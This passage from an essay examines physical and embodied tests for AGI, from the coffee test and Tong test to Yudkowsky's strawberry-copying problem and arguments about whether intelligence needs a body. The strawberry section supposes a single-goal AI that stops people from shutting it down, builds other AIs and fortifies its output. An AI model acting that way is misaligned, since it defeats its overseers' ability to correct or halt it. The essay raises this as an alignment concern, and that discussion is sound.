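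The idea is attractive, but the score is hard to interpret. A system that leaves the cup near the edge may not care, may not have noticed the cup, or may have learned not to touch people's things without permission. Only the first is clearly a failure of values. A system that moves the cup might just have been trained on many examples of cups near edges. The examiners would need many variations of the scene to tell these explanations apart, including some where the system should leave the cup alone.

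Two features of the platform also limit what a high score would mean. First, its supply of tasks is practically endless, but the prototype builds them by arranging objects from a library in indoor rooms, so an object that nobody has modeled will never appear. Peng and colleagues also accept that in practice an examiner would test only a finite selection of tasks. Second, the platform fills in for missing abilities. If a system can't see, for example, built-in software can supply the vision. This lets more systems take part, but a completed task may then be partly due to the platform.

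### How the tests compare

| Test | Fixed or open task | World | Standard | Judge or measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test (Hall's protocol) | Fixed goal, in homes that nobody prepared | Real | A 10-year-old | The householder's taste; no pass rate |
| Employment test | Open list of jobs | Real | Human workers | Share of jobs that machines can do acceptably |
| Robot college student | Fixed goal, with years of varied tasks | Real | Human students | University staff, who award the degree |
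| Flat-pack furniture test | Fixed type of task; the product could vary | Real | None stated | Finished furniture, or correct help to a partner; no pass mark |
| Embodied Turing test | Open, but limited to what one species does | Real or simulated | An animal | Comparison with the living animal's behavior |
| Tong test | Open, with tasks generated for each test | Simulated in the prototype | Human development and values | Levels on five abilities and on values |

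Real-world tests include surprises that the author of a simulation might not think to include, such as the clutter in a stranger's kitchen. But every trial needs a willing household and a robot that won't damage things, and two robots never face quite the same test. A simulator can test a thousand systems in identical rooms overnight.

Adams and colleagues recommended a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks, rather than a single chore or an unlimited supply, in a setting that the developers could not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. A version set in a stranger's home might include making coffee, doing laundry, fixing a leaking tap and finding a lost pair of glasses. Adams and colleagues worried that developers would write a separate program for each task and add a simple switch to choose between them. To partly address this, they suggested including tasks that require learning,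 so that even the separate programs would have to be able to learn a great deal.

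## Tests that ask a machine to produce or transform an object

Asking a machine to make an object appear and then turn it into another is not an established test for AGI. The request is also ambiguous, because making an object appear could mean fetching it, manufacturing it, faking its appearance with a stage trick, or creating it from nothing.

### Four ways to make something appear

Fetching an object takes the least skill. A robot could get a strawberry from the refrigerator, and an AI with no body could order a box from a shop and later exchange it for cherries. Understanding the request may be harder. *Identify goal concept*, an article on Arbital, a website with material on AI safety, describes the problem of asking an AGI for a strawberry "and not a fake plastic strawberry either." A machine that checks its work through a webcam might accept anything that looks right on camera.

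*Speech to Reality* (Kyaw, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at MIT that makes simple furniture from spoken requests. When a person says "I want a simple stool," a language model picks out the words "simple stool" and another AI model generates a three-dimensional shape. Software divides the space around the shape into 10-centimeter cubes and assigns a block to every cube that contains any part of the shape. A robot arm then stacks the blocks, which hold together with magnets. The team made stools, chairs, tables, shelves, a dog and a letter T, each in under five minutes. According to *Making Physical Objects with Generative AI and Robotic Assembly* (2025), an inexpensive arm that hobbyists assemble at home from 3D-printed parts would also work.

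The system built every object from the same 40 blocks, so it could reuse the blocks from a stool to make a shelf, although people took the stool apart by hand and put the blocks back on the conveyor belt. The model that generated the shapes did not account for the number of blocks available or whether the result would stand up, so Kyaw and colleagues wrote rules to correct its designs, such as shrinking any that need more than 40 blocks and removing blocks that stick out too far. They checked four designs without these corrections, and each had a fault that would have stopped or endangered the assembly. The rules apply only to blocks of this kind, so the variety of shapes is weak evidence that the system understands furniture.

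Asking for a second object makes the test harder to prepare for if the examiner names it only after the machine has finished the first, because the machine's makers can't simply have hidden the right object in advance. They could get around this by giving the machine reusable blocks, but then everything it makes will be blocky.

Stage magicians also make objects appear and change, and some robots perform magic tricks. Cooney and Vinel (2025), in *Magic in Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)*, mention one that could take the first or second card from the top of a deck twice as fast as a human magician. The organizers of a robot magic competition chose magic partly because a completely open contest, with entries ranging from single motors to shared laboratory robots, would have been very hard to judge, according to *2017 Competitions*. *An analysis and review of robot magic shows* treats such shows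 as a benchmark for entertainer robots, which is a much narrower goal than AGI.

An audience's amazement is weak evidence of the performer's intelligence. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) describes a robot that teases customers as some ice cream sellers do, by keeping the cone just out of reach. It has five patterns of movement, such as bouncing the cone from side to side or swinging it away in a large arc when a hand gets close. The designers took these from human sellers, who had already worked out what fools people. In other magic acts the robot is only a prop, so *Humanoid robot magic show performance* uses tricks that depend on the robot's own skill. A hidden person may also be controlling the robot, a technique that robotics researchers use in experiments and call "Wizard of Oz". Inventing a good trick would be more impressive than performing one, because the machine would have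 to predict what the audience would notice and believe.

Creating a strawberry from nothing is impossible under the known laws of physics, because mass is a form of energy and energy can't come from nowhere. Physicists can turn energy into matter, but it takes an enormous amount. For a 20-gram strawberry,

$$E = mc^2 = 0.02\ \text{kg} \times (3 \times 10^8\ \text{m/s})^2 = 1.8 \times 10^{15}\ \text{J}$$

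Known processes also produce an equal amount of antimatter, which doubles the energy needed to roughly the electricity the world generates in a quarter of an hour. A machine that did this would still be using energy, so it would not be creating anything from nothing.

Any AGI would fail this test, because no amount of intelligence makes it possible to violate a conservation law. Passing therefore can't be necessary for being an AGI. It is technically sufficient, but only because nothing could pass.

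An apparent pass would therefore point to a trick or to a process the observers didn't understand. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky imagined showing people in the Middle Ages the design for an air conditioner. They would have no reason to think it worked any better than "a mystic pentagram," because it relies on laws they didn't know. Yudkowsky acknowledged that we can call some things physically impossible if our model of the universe is correct, "which it might not be." Still, anyone who sees a strawberry appear on an empty plate should look for a hidden compartment before giving up on the conservation of energy. One check is to put the machine and its supplies in a sealed box on a scale. If the weight stays the same, the strawberry probably came from something already in the box.

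### The strawberry problem

Yudkowsky wanted a task that was extremely hard but broke no laws of physics. In the conversation with Harris, the task was to "make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level" and put them on a plate. In a later interview, Yudkowsky described a version in which the AI receives a strawberry and has to make another that matches it. The two should look the same under an optical microscope but might differ under a scanning electron microscope.

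Strawberry growers already clone their plants, but even two berries from one plant differ in size, shape and the arrangement of their cells, so matching genes would not be enough. A strawberry has millions of cells, and nobody knows how to control where each one ends up. Yudkowsky chose the task because it is "difficult enough to force the AI to invent new technology," in this case sophisticated biotechnology. It also involves no deep moral question, so nobody could blame a failure on disagreement about ethics.

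The AI must also avoid "destroying the whole damned universe" in the process. Yudkowsky was concerned that a very capable AI with this one goal might build other superintelligent AIs to help with the biotechnology, stop people from shutting it down, or surround the strawberries with giant fortresses. Each of these could make it slightly more certain that the strawberries were on the plate, and with no other goal, the AI would have no reason to hold back.

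Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, used a version in which the AI must then do nothing else, and explained what each part of the task would show. Copying a strawberry at the level of cells would show great capability. Copying a strawberry instead of doing something else would show that people can direct the AI. Stopping afterward would show either that the AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, or that it understands very precisely what people mean by doing nothing. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes the kind of system that would suit such a task. It would complete limited jobs once and for all, within limited space, time and effort, and could ask its users about anything ambiguous.

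Yudkowsky posed the strawberry problem as a challenge in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and not as a definition of AGI. He thought that solving it would be 90% of the work of alignment, "if not 99%." It would be a poor definition of AGI, because an AI that made perfect strawberries and then built a fortress around them would fail for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Only the copying part of the task is therefore of much use as a test for AGI.

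Some objections concern the requirement that the AI do nothing else. In the comments under Soares's post, one reader wrote that the AI must change other things in the world, since the atoms for the strawberry have to come from somewhere and even a simulation uses energy. Another replied that people could put the materials in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary, and require only that the AI not steer the world outside.

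Another critic doubted that even a highly intelligent, well-aligned AI would pass the strawberry problem. To pass, an AI that cared about people would have to finish the strawberries and then do nothing while nearly two people died every second. The critic also thought it very unnatural for an intelligent mind to want one strawberry and nothing more, and doubted that anyone could raise a human to have such a narrow goal.

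### Coffee instead of strawberries

The reader who raised the question of atoms suggested using the coffee test instead, because it would be easy to check whether the robot had affected anything outside the home. The reader also argued that if Yudkowsky was right about how hard alignment is, making coffee consistently should be just as hard.

The reply was that making coffee is much easier. The robot could be "dramatically less smart," and people could easily understand the task, oversee it and check the result. A person could even attach a camera to the robot and steer it by remote control.

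The reply is convincing as a point about alignment, which is difficult largely because people can't follow the work of the systems they need to control. Anyone can follow the making of a pot of coffee. But the same facts count in favor of the coffee task as a test for AGI. If a person steering the robot can do the task, it requires no more than human intelligence, which is the level an AGI has to reach. The result is also easy to inspect, whereas an examiner checking that two strawberries matched would have to compare millions of cells, and might have to cut both fruits into very thin slices.

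### A thousand people for a hundred years

The strawberry problem is supposed to force a machine to invent something remarkable. A commenter in an online discussion argued that people aren't particularly confused about how to solve it, and sketched a plan.

Researchers would first cross two fully inbred plants to get genetically identical ovules, the parts that become seeds. Then they would learn to grow the fruit off the plant in a controlled environment, which has some precedent with tomatoes. They would reduce the strawberry's genome to the minimum and perhaps engineer the cells to divide only when exposed to light. The fruit would grow in the dark, in microgravity and at a constant temperature, with growth hormone supplied from outside. The researchers would adjust the process until it gave the same result every time, then grow two. Since one version of the problem specifies "this particular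 plate," they would also have to preserve the plate, possibly for centuries.

The commenter guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years, mostly using human labor and computers. The work would consist of "learning millions of little fiddly things about the real world," and no single idea would be too hard for people to come up with. Someone objected that tiny differences early in growth would become large ones, so the researchers would have to keep correcting the cells as they developed. The commenter agreed and suggested aiming light at precise points inside the fruit. The commenter expected this exact plan to fail but thought the researchers would find better ones along the way.

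This plan produces two strawberries that match each other, which satisfies the 2018 wording but not the later one, in which the AI has to copy a strawberry that someone else supplies. The supplied strawberry grew without any of the plan's controls, so the researchers would also need a way to record where its cells are and reproduce the arrangement.

If a plan like this can work, two identical strawberries would not prove that their maker had a great insight. By contrast, the commenter thought that proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, depends mainly on insight. If the contrast is right, a machine's ability to prove hard theorems is little help in predicting how soon it could copy a strawberry.

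The strawberries would not prove that a single general system had made them either. A commenter on Soares's post described how human engineers might divide the problem among narrow AI systems. Some would help design microscopic robots to burrow through a strawberry and take readings. Others would infer the strawberry's structure from the readings and control the printing of a copy. The commenter thought that no part of this required an AI to pursue a goal for more than a month. A skeptic of such arrangements argued that hard research involves many high-level decisions, and that people can make them well only after spending a long time getting to know the problem. If so, people who handed most of the work to AI would soon be unable to direct it.

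But a machine that made the strawberries quickly and alone would still provide strong evidence of general ability. A thousand people working for a hundred years is 100,000 person-years of labor. To do the same work in one year without human help, a machine would have to plan an enormous number of experiments in fields from genetics to optics, notice when they went wrong and change course. Even if each step was routine, it is hard to see how a narrow system could do all this. The machine's speed might come mostly from running thousands of copies at once, but it would still need to be capable in all those fields. Examiners would therefore need to know how long the work took, how much people helped and what equipment the machine started with.

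### From jam to copied cells

Most ways of transforming an object are far easier than copying a strawberry. The table lists five in rough order of difficulty. The last column assumes a person working alone with the right equipment.

| Transformation | Planning | Knowledge | Equipment | Could one person do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking strawberries into jam | A few steps that the cook can't undo | A recipe and some experience | A stove and a pan | Yes, with little training |
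| Assembling parts into a shelf | An order in which each part has support | How the parts fit and what holds them up | Hand tools or a robot arm | Yes |
| Synthesizing strawberry flavoring | A route from available chemicals to the product, then purification | Reactions, by-products and hazards | A chemistry laboratory | Yes, if a trained chemist uses a known route |
| Growing strawberry tissue | Weeks of care, with corrections | How cells respond to nutrients and hormones | A sterile laboratory | A trained biologist could grow a mass of cells, but a whole fruit is much harder |
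| Copying a strawberry at the level of cells | A research program to invent the method | Biology that nobody has yet | Instruments that nobody has built | No, and no existing team could either |

Cooking takes more than following instructions. Fruit varies in ripeness and water content, for example, so a cook making jam has to judge when it will set. But a bread machine can turn flour into bread with little more than a motor, a heater and a timer, because its designers dealt with the variation in advance by specifying the ingredients.

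Assembly depends more on the order of the steps. When Kyaw and colleagues tried placing the blocks for a table in a simple fixed order, some blocks had no neighbor to attach to, so the software had to search for a better sequence. Mistakes are usually easy to fix, since the robot can take the parts off and try again.

To make ethyl methylphenylglycidate, a common strawberry flavoring, a chemist reacts two industrial chemicals unrelated to strawberries. The chemist can't see the molecules and has to infer from measurements whether the reaction has worked. Repeating a published method takes care and training, but finding a route to a new molecule means working backward from the product to chemicals that one can buy, which can take years. AI systems can do some of this kind of thinking, as they already do in designing proteins, while people or robots do the laboratory work.

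Living tissue largely builds itself. The grower provides conditions in which cells divide and specialize, rather than placing each cell. This makes the task easier in one way, but it also makes the product a poor sign of intelligence, because a strawberry plant turns air, water and minerals into strawberries without any intelligence.

Copying at the level of cells takes away this advantage. A plant's cells can settle into any arrangement that makes a working fruit, but the copier has to produce one particular arrangement out of an astronomical number.

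Success on these tests depends on equipment as well as intelligence. A skilled chemist can't make flavoring without equipment, and an automated factory can make it by the ton. If a machine fails because it lacks a centrifuge, the failure isn't evidence about its intelligence, so a fair test would compare the machine with people who have the same equipment. By that standard, copying cells can't be necessary for human-level AGI, because no human can do it.

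The tasks in the middle of the table seem more useful, as long as the examiner chooses the product on the day of the test, as with flat-pack furniture. For example, the examiner might give the machine a well-stocked but unfamiliar laboratory and ask for a molecule that doesn't appear in its instructions or training data. Trained chemists pass tests like this in their work.

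## Whether general intelligence must include physical skill

Suppose the machine in that laboratory works out a complete plan for making the molecule but has no arm to lift a flask. It fails the test, but people can disagree about whether the failure counts against its being an AGI. Some hold that physical skill is part of general intelligence, so a system without it falls short by definition. Others hold that a mind needs a body to develop, so a system that never had one will also lack understanding. These claims set different requirements. A chemist who became paralyzed at 40 would meet only the second, having no physical skill but plenty of experience of living in a body.

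### Turing's line between the physical and the intellectual

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted a test that would draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. The judge communicates with the candidates by teleprinter and can't see, touch or hear them. Candidates may boast about their strength or heroism, but the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations." The reasoning is roughly this:

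1. A test of thinking should not penalize a candidate for lacking something that has nothing to do with thinking.
2. Physical capacities have nothing to do with thinking.
3. Therefore, the test should leave physical capacities out.

Turing's examples support the second premise. Artificial skin would not make a machine think better, and it would be silly to rate a machine as less intelligent for losing a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an airplane.

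Turing's examples of skin, beauty and speed show that some physical capacities are irrelevant to thinking, but the premise is true only if all of them are. Finding the coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a harder case, because it is a physical task but much of its difficulty lies in working out where to look. A defender of Turing could reply that a judge can ask a candidate how it would search the kitchen instead of watching it search.

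Even typed questions may test whether something has a body. *Peeking Behind the Screen* argues that only something with a human body and a human life could pass a rigorous version of Turing's test. A judge could ask, for example, whether a coin or a key is harder to pick up with cold fingers. The paper treats this as a defect and compares the test to one that certifies people as strong only if they can lift an enormous rock. Anyone who passed would be strong, but nobody ever will, so the test is useless for finding strong people.

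Turing was less certain whether a body would help in building a thinking machine. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but Turing thought this need not matter much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had been educated through two-way communication with a teacher. He also described giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try both this approach and starting with something abstract like chess.

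Keller's education supports Turing's argument less than it seems to. It shows that a mind can develop without sight or hearing, but Keller still had a body. She learned by touch, as her teacher spelled words into her hand, and she could move around among the things the words named.

### Descartes and Harnad on action

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests, one of language and one of action, to tell a person from a machine built to look like one. The machine would be unable to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. It would also fail at some actions, even if it did others as well as people or better.

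The argument about action starts from the idea that reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. No machine could have enough arrangements for everything that happens in life, so it would eventually meet a situation it could not handle.

This test measures breadth more than dexterity. Descartes accepted that a machine might surpass people at particular actions, and a robot that makes excellent coffee but can do little else would be such a machine.

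Computers undermine Descartes's premise that a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action. Turing's paper explains that one digital computer with enough memory and speed can do the work of any other if it has the right program, so nobody needs to design a new machine for each process. Descartes's test still applies, because a robot that coped with all the situations of ordinary life would remove his reason for denying that machines can reason.

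The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar demand in his total Turing test, described in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991). Partly because people can do much more than type, he required a candidate to do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, so that a person could not tell it from a real one.

Another reason concerned the meaning of words. Imagine trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. Every definition leads to more words, and the search goes round in circles. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and thought the solution was direct experience of objects. The argument has three steps:

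1. A system whose words connect only with other words could not go on talking sensibly about the world indefinitely.
2. Only perception and action can connect words with things.
3. Therefore, a system that can go on talking sensibly about the world must be able to perceive and act, even if nobody has tested whether it can.

Harnad also pointed out that many species can act in the world without language, whereas he knew of none that had language but couldn't act.

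The first premise now looks doubtful. Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects "till doomsday" with only hearsay to go on. Large language models learned to do something close to this from text. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues noted in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that such models passed some versions of the Turing test.

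A defender of Harnad might say that the models borrow experience from the people with bodies who wrote the text. That may be true, but if so, models can succeed with borrowed experience. The defender might also say that the models don't really mean anything by their words. That objection is about whether a system has a mind, while AGI is usually a matter of what a system can do.

The second premise may also require less than a robot. To connect the word "strawberry" with strawberries, a system needs to be able to recognize them but doesn't need to be able to slice them, so a camera might be enough.

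Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, a reply to Harnad, argued against adding a robot to Turing's typed test. If language depends on the ability to perceive and act, the typed test already tests that ability indirectly, and the robot is unnecessary. If language doesn't depend on it, a system could understand language and still fail the robotic part, so the total Turing test would not be a valid test of understanding.

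One answer is that an unnecessary test can still be useful. Conversations are limited in length and judges make mistakes, so a robotic trial might expose a fake that passed the conversational test. But this makes the robotic trial only additional evidence, and Harnad wanted it to be a requirement.

### Tan and Jaiswal's two claims

*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) claims that AGI requires embodiment and that embodiment is the key to demonstrating AGI convincingly.

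One argument that general intelligence must include physical skill is that interest in AGI comes mainly from the hope of general-purpose robots, so an AGI that couldn't act in the world would be much less useful. This shows that people want robots, but a system can lack the physical skills people want and still be intelligent.

Tan and Jaiswal anticipated the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics, while AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning. They replied that one could use the same argument to exclude vision and language from AGI, until only abstract reasoning was left. In their view, decades of early AI research had shown that this kind of abstraction leaves out much of what makes the problem hard. This is a good reply to anyone who calls a skill "just robotics" because machines lack it, but someone with an independent reason to keep language and vision can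 still leave out motor control.

They also argued that planning depends on physical facts. A system can't plan a route through a building without considering the headroom and how much weight the floor can bear. An architect can check both from drawings, though, so the system needs to know about physical limits but doesn't need to have experienced them.

Their most interesting argument is that language is an incomplete description of reality. Whether someone may eat a particular banana depends on who owns it, whether they are allergic, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is made of wax. Even judging ripeness ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that color without harm. This seems right, but it requires only that somebody has eaten the bananas. Most people who know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous, for example, have never tried one.

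Tan and Jaiswal also predicted that most discerning AI researchers would not be fully convinced by a system until it had controlled a robot successfully in "live, uncontrolled interactions for an extended period of time." Superhuman chess and high scores on law exams had not convinced them, though written tests of common sense would probably convince some. Because only real-world performance would convince most of them, Tan and Jaiswal concluded that it is a "truer and more definitive reflection of AGI."

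This conclusion doesn't follow, because what persuades people depends partly on the people. Jurors often find confident eyewitnesses persuasive, even though such witnesses can be wrong. To draw a conclusion about the nature of intelligence from what persuades researchers, Tan and Jaiswal would need to show that researchers were unconvinced *because* the systems lacked bodies. In 2023 there were other explanations, including two that appear in their essay: language models made up facts and did badly on tests of common sense.

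The argument also risks being circular. Early in the essay, Tan and Jaiswal give the need for embodiment as a reason to expect that embodied demonstrations will be the most convincing. They can't then use how convincing those demonstrations are to show that embodiment is needed.

Even if AGI requires embodiment, it is unclear why only a robot in the real world could demonstrate it. Their definition of embodiment includes virtual environments, so a figure in a simulator could have all the embodiment that AGI requires.

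The real world is demanding because it is unpredictable, it keeps changing while a system is thinking, and no situation repeats exactly. But this is also true of a lot of work that needs no body. A system that ran a mail-order business for a year would have to deal with lost parcels, fraud, new tax rules and customers who changed their minds. If researchers found that as convincing as a year of housework, then housework would be a good test because of the lack of control over conditions, not because of the physical contact.

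A good argument for long, varied trials remains. Tan and Jaiswal observe that few people could pass a bar exam but billions get themselves food, drink and shelter every day, and that an ordinary day can require almost any human ability. Success over many such days would be strong evidence of general intelligence, though how strong depends on how likely a narrower system would be to succeed too.

### Necessary but perhaps not sufficient

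In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) offer a more cautious hypothesis, that embodiment is necessary but not necessarily sufficient for general intelligence. They define an embodied system as one that senses its environment, acts on it, and has an identity that persists through time. Such a system may be simulated, so it could meet their condition and still fail every test of physical skill.

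Those who think general intelligence must include physical skill argue that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They also argue that if intelligence means adaptive behavior that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing world, then many animals have it. Finally, they argue that the complex behavior of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans, an idea that also underlies the embodied Turing test.

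The fact that all undisputed examples of intelligence have bodies shows that embodied creatures can be intelligent, but not that only they can. Those creatures also need oxygen, yet nobody expects an AGI to need it. Defining intelligence broadly enough to include biological reproduction comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a system with no body can't reproduce in that sense. By that standard, a beetle might count as more intelligent than a machine that proves theorems. The continuity between species explains how human intelligence arose, but engineers may find another way to produce intelligence.

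Fellous and colleagues have a better argument, based on learning. A system that explores and changes its environment can learn what its actions cause and use that experience to predict and plan. This suggests that systems without bodies will have gaps in their understanding that also show up in mental work. If researchers keep looking for such gaps and find none that experience in a body would fill, the hypothesis will become hard to defend.

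The report also suggests that embodiment may be key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already have, to "actual" general intelligence. Harnad had drawn a similar contrast, noting that a simulated airplane can't fly. The contrast applies better to making coffee, since simulated coffee can't be drunk, than to mathematics, where a simulated mathematician can still produce a valid proof.

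### Definitions that leave the body out

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined nine earlier accounts of AGI before proposing their own. They rate systems on cognitive, or non-physical, tasks. To reach "Competent AGI," a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of these tasks. They also require the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help. Their definition doesn't require physical ability, but they acknowledge that a system might need a body to acquire the knowledge for some cognitive tasks.

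Their reasons for leaving out physical tasks are rather weak. They observe that most definitions of AGI concern non-physical tasks, and that the physical abilities of AI systems seem to lag behind the rest. But those definitions could be bad ones, and the lag only explains why excluding physical tasks is convenient, not why they would be irrelevant.

A more principled reason comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test results:

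- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. The definition leaves out motor skill and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors." An actuator is a part that produces movement, such as a motor.

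It would be unfair to count a weak motor against a system's intelligence. But the list includes hearing, which also depends on hardware, in this case a microphone. One of the speed tests even measures how quickly and accurately a system can move a mouse pointer, which looks a lot like a motor skill.

Teleoperation also shows that physical skill depends partly on control. Suppose a robot drops cups when its own software controls it but handles them well when a person operates it remotely. The motors and sensors are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the control. Examiners could use this comparison to assess a robot's control separately from its hardware, provided the operator saw only what the robot's sensors recorded.

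Adding physical skill as an eleventh ability, with the same weight as the others, would change measured progress only slightly, but it could change whether a system counts as an AGI. If GPT-5 scored zero on physical skill, its total would fall from 57% to 52%. A system that scored 100% on the original ten abilities and zero on physical skill would fall to 91%, and so would no longer be an AGI.

A newer framework from Google DeepMind includes motor control. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide intelligence into ten faculties. One, "generation," covers producing text and speech, operating a computer and controlling a body. They write that a system that lags behind humans in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. Three of the researchers, including Morris, also worked on the earlier framework.

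But the rule applies to whole faculties, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores within each one. Whether this framework makes physical skill necessary depends on that choice. If examiners averaged the scores, a system that wrote and spoke very well might score above the human median for generation even if it couldn't control a body at all. If they required a minimum score on every ability, the same system would fail.

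### The argument from disability

The most direct argument against requiring physical skill is about people:

1. Some people who can't move their limbs are as intelligent as anyone else.
2. If general intelligence required physical skill, these people would not have it.
3. Therefore, general intelligence does not require physical skill.

Hauser objected to Harnad's total Turing test because it threatened to exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralyzed. He added that no individual can do most of the things that people can do. Many blind people make better use of their hearing than sighted people do, and humans have a poor sense of smell compared with dogs.

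Harnad had anticipated the objection about blind people and answered that researchers should first model the normal case and deal with exceptions later. That may be good advice for planning research, but a definition of intelligence has to apply correctly to everyone.

A better reply to the argument from disability is that paralysis takes away physical skill but not necessarily the other benefits of having a body. Someone who becomes paralyzed at 40 has already spent decades handling objects, and someone who has never walked may still see, hear and feel. Harnad doubted that a mind could survive the loss of every sense. So the argument refutes the claim that physical skill is part of general intelligence, but not the claim that a mind needs some kind of embodiment to develop. The mind may not need much movement, however, since children with spinal muscular atrophy who never learn to walk typically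 develop normal intelligence.

Someone might also object that we can assume less about a machine than about a person. We have good reason to think that a paralyzed adult knows how kitchens work, because we know a lot about people, but we would have to test a machine for that knowledge.

One way to test a machine without a body is to have it direct a person. A paralyzed person can make coffee by telling a helper what to do, and the machine could do the same in a stranger's kitchen, watching through a camera. The helper would follow its instructions literally and volunteer nothing. This reverses teleoperation, because the human carries out the machine's decisions. A theorem prover that succeeded in many kitchens would have shown much of the common sense that the coffee test is meant to measure. If it failed, its lack of arms would not explain the failure.

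### Different bodies

Tests in human homes favor bodies of roughly human size and shape. An octopus would do badly on the coffee test however clever it was. Tan and Jaiswal note that an AGI in a child-sized robot would have different abilities from one in a truck-sized robot.

If the same program were moved from the small robot to the large one, it could now lift a car but could no longer get through the kitchen door. If physical skill were part of intelligence, changing the body would change the program's intelligence. It seems more natural to say that the program is as intelligent as before but can do different things.

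Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. They admit that this has an odd consequence, similar to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Someone who accepts that could also accept that a robot becomes more intelligent when given a better arm. This position is consistent, but it means we can't say how intelligent a program is without specifying its body.

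Another option is to test how well a system learns to use whatever body it has. *Physical AI* treats adapting one model to several kinds of robot as a separate research topic. A program that learned to control an unfamiliar body as quickly as people learn to drive a car would show a general ability, whatever that body was good at.

It is also unclear how humanlike the rest of the system must be. In *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, Harnad argued that requiring a machine to match the internal workings of the brain would be too strict, because nobody knows which details of the brain matter. He still required it to match all of a person's robotic abilities, although nobody knows which of those matter for intelligence either. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, think that a system may not need every human sense to behave intelligently. They also note that some machines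 have a sense that people lack, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

### A correction or a lower bar?

Melanie Mitchell writes in Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical skill when machines kept struggling to handle objects. This can sound like an accusation that researchers lowered their standards.

Turing separated physical from intellectual capacities in 1950, long before robots had been tried much at physical tasks. Morris and colleagues report that Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term AGI from 2001 for machines that could do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition refers to industrial and military operations, but even it was less physical than that suggests. The fuller version in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* is about replacing "human brains" in tasks like running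 a mine (as distinct from digging in one) or piloting an airplane.

On the other hand, Nilsson's employment test and Hall's version of the coffee test both came after 2001, and Goertzel himself proposed the robot college student test. The physical and non-physical ideas of AGI evidently coexisted for years. These examples don't refute Mitchell's account, which described which definitions were common, but they show that the non-physical idea was not invented to excuse robots' poor physical skills.

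The preference for mental work may be much older than AI. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, connect Turing's distinction with an 1854 report that led to written exams for the British civil service. One of the report's aims was to separate "mechanical and intellectual labour." They write that, under such exams, the person who could describe a broken boiler and order the parts counted as more intelligent than the person who mended it. The distinction could still be useful despite its snobbish origins, but it obscures the thinking involved in mending a boiler.

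Hendrycks and colleagues gave long-term memory storage the same weight as the other abilities, even though GPT-5 scored zero on it. If they had left out physical skill simply to make the standard easier for machines to meet, they would probably have left out memory storage too.

In 2022 Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for judging AGI. One was working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The others were understanding a movie, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Three years later he coauthored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which does not include cooking. He may have changed his mind, or he may not agree with every choice in a paper with more than 30 authors.

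Dropping physical skill from the definition of AGI seems to correct it if the term is meant to describe intelligence, because the argument from disability shows that intelligence doesn't require physical skill. But if AGI means a machine that could do nearly all human work, the change seems to weaken the standard, since much of that work is manual. It is misleading to announce that AGI has arrived under the narrower definition and then predict the effects of AGI under the broader one, such as the end of most jobs.

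### "Physical AGI" as a separate term

Using "AGI" for mental abilities and "physical AGI" for systems that can also act in the world would avoid some of this confusion. For example, Morris and a roboticist who insists on physical skill might agree on everything that a system can and can't do if it proves theorems and can do any desk job but can't control a robot. If so, they would disagree only about whether to call it "AGI", and a second term would settle that.

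Fellous and colleagues would probably still disagree with them. If embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, a system that had never had a body, even a simulated one, should do worse at some desk jobs than its test results suggest. This is a prediction about the system, so defining the terms differently can't make it true or false.

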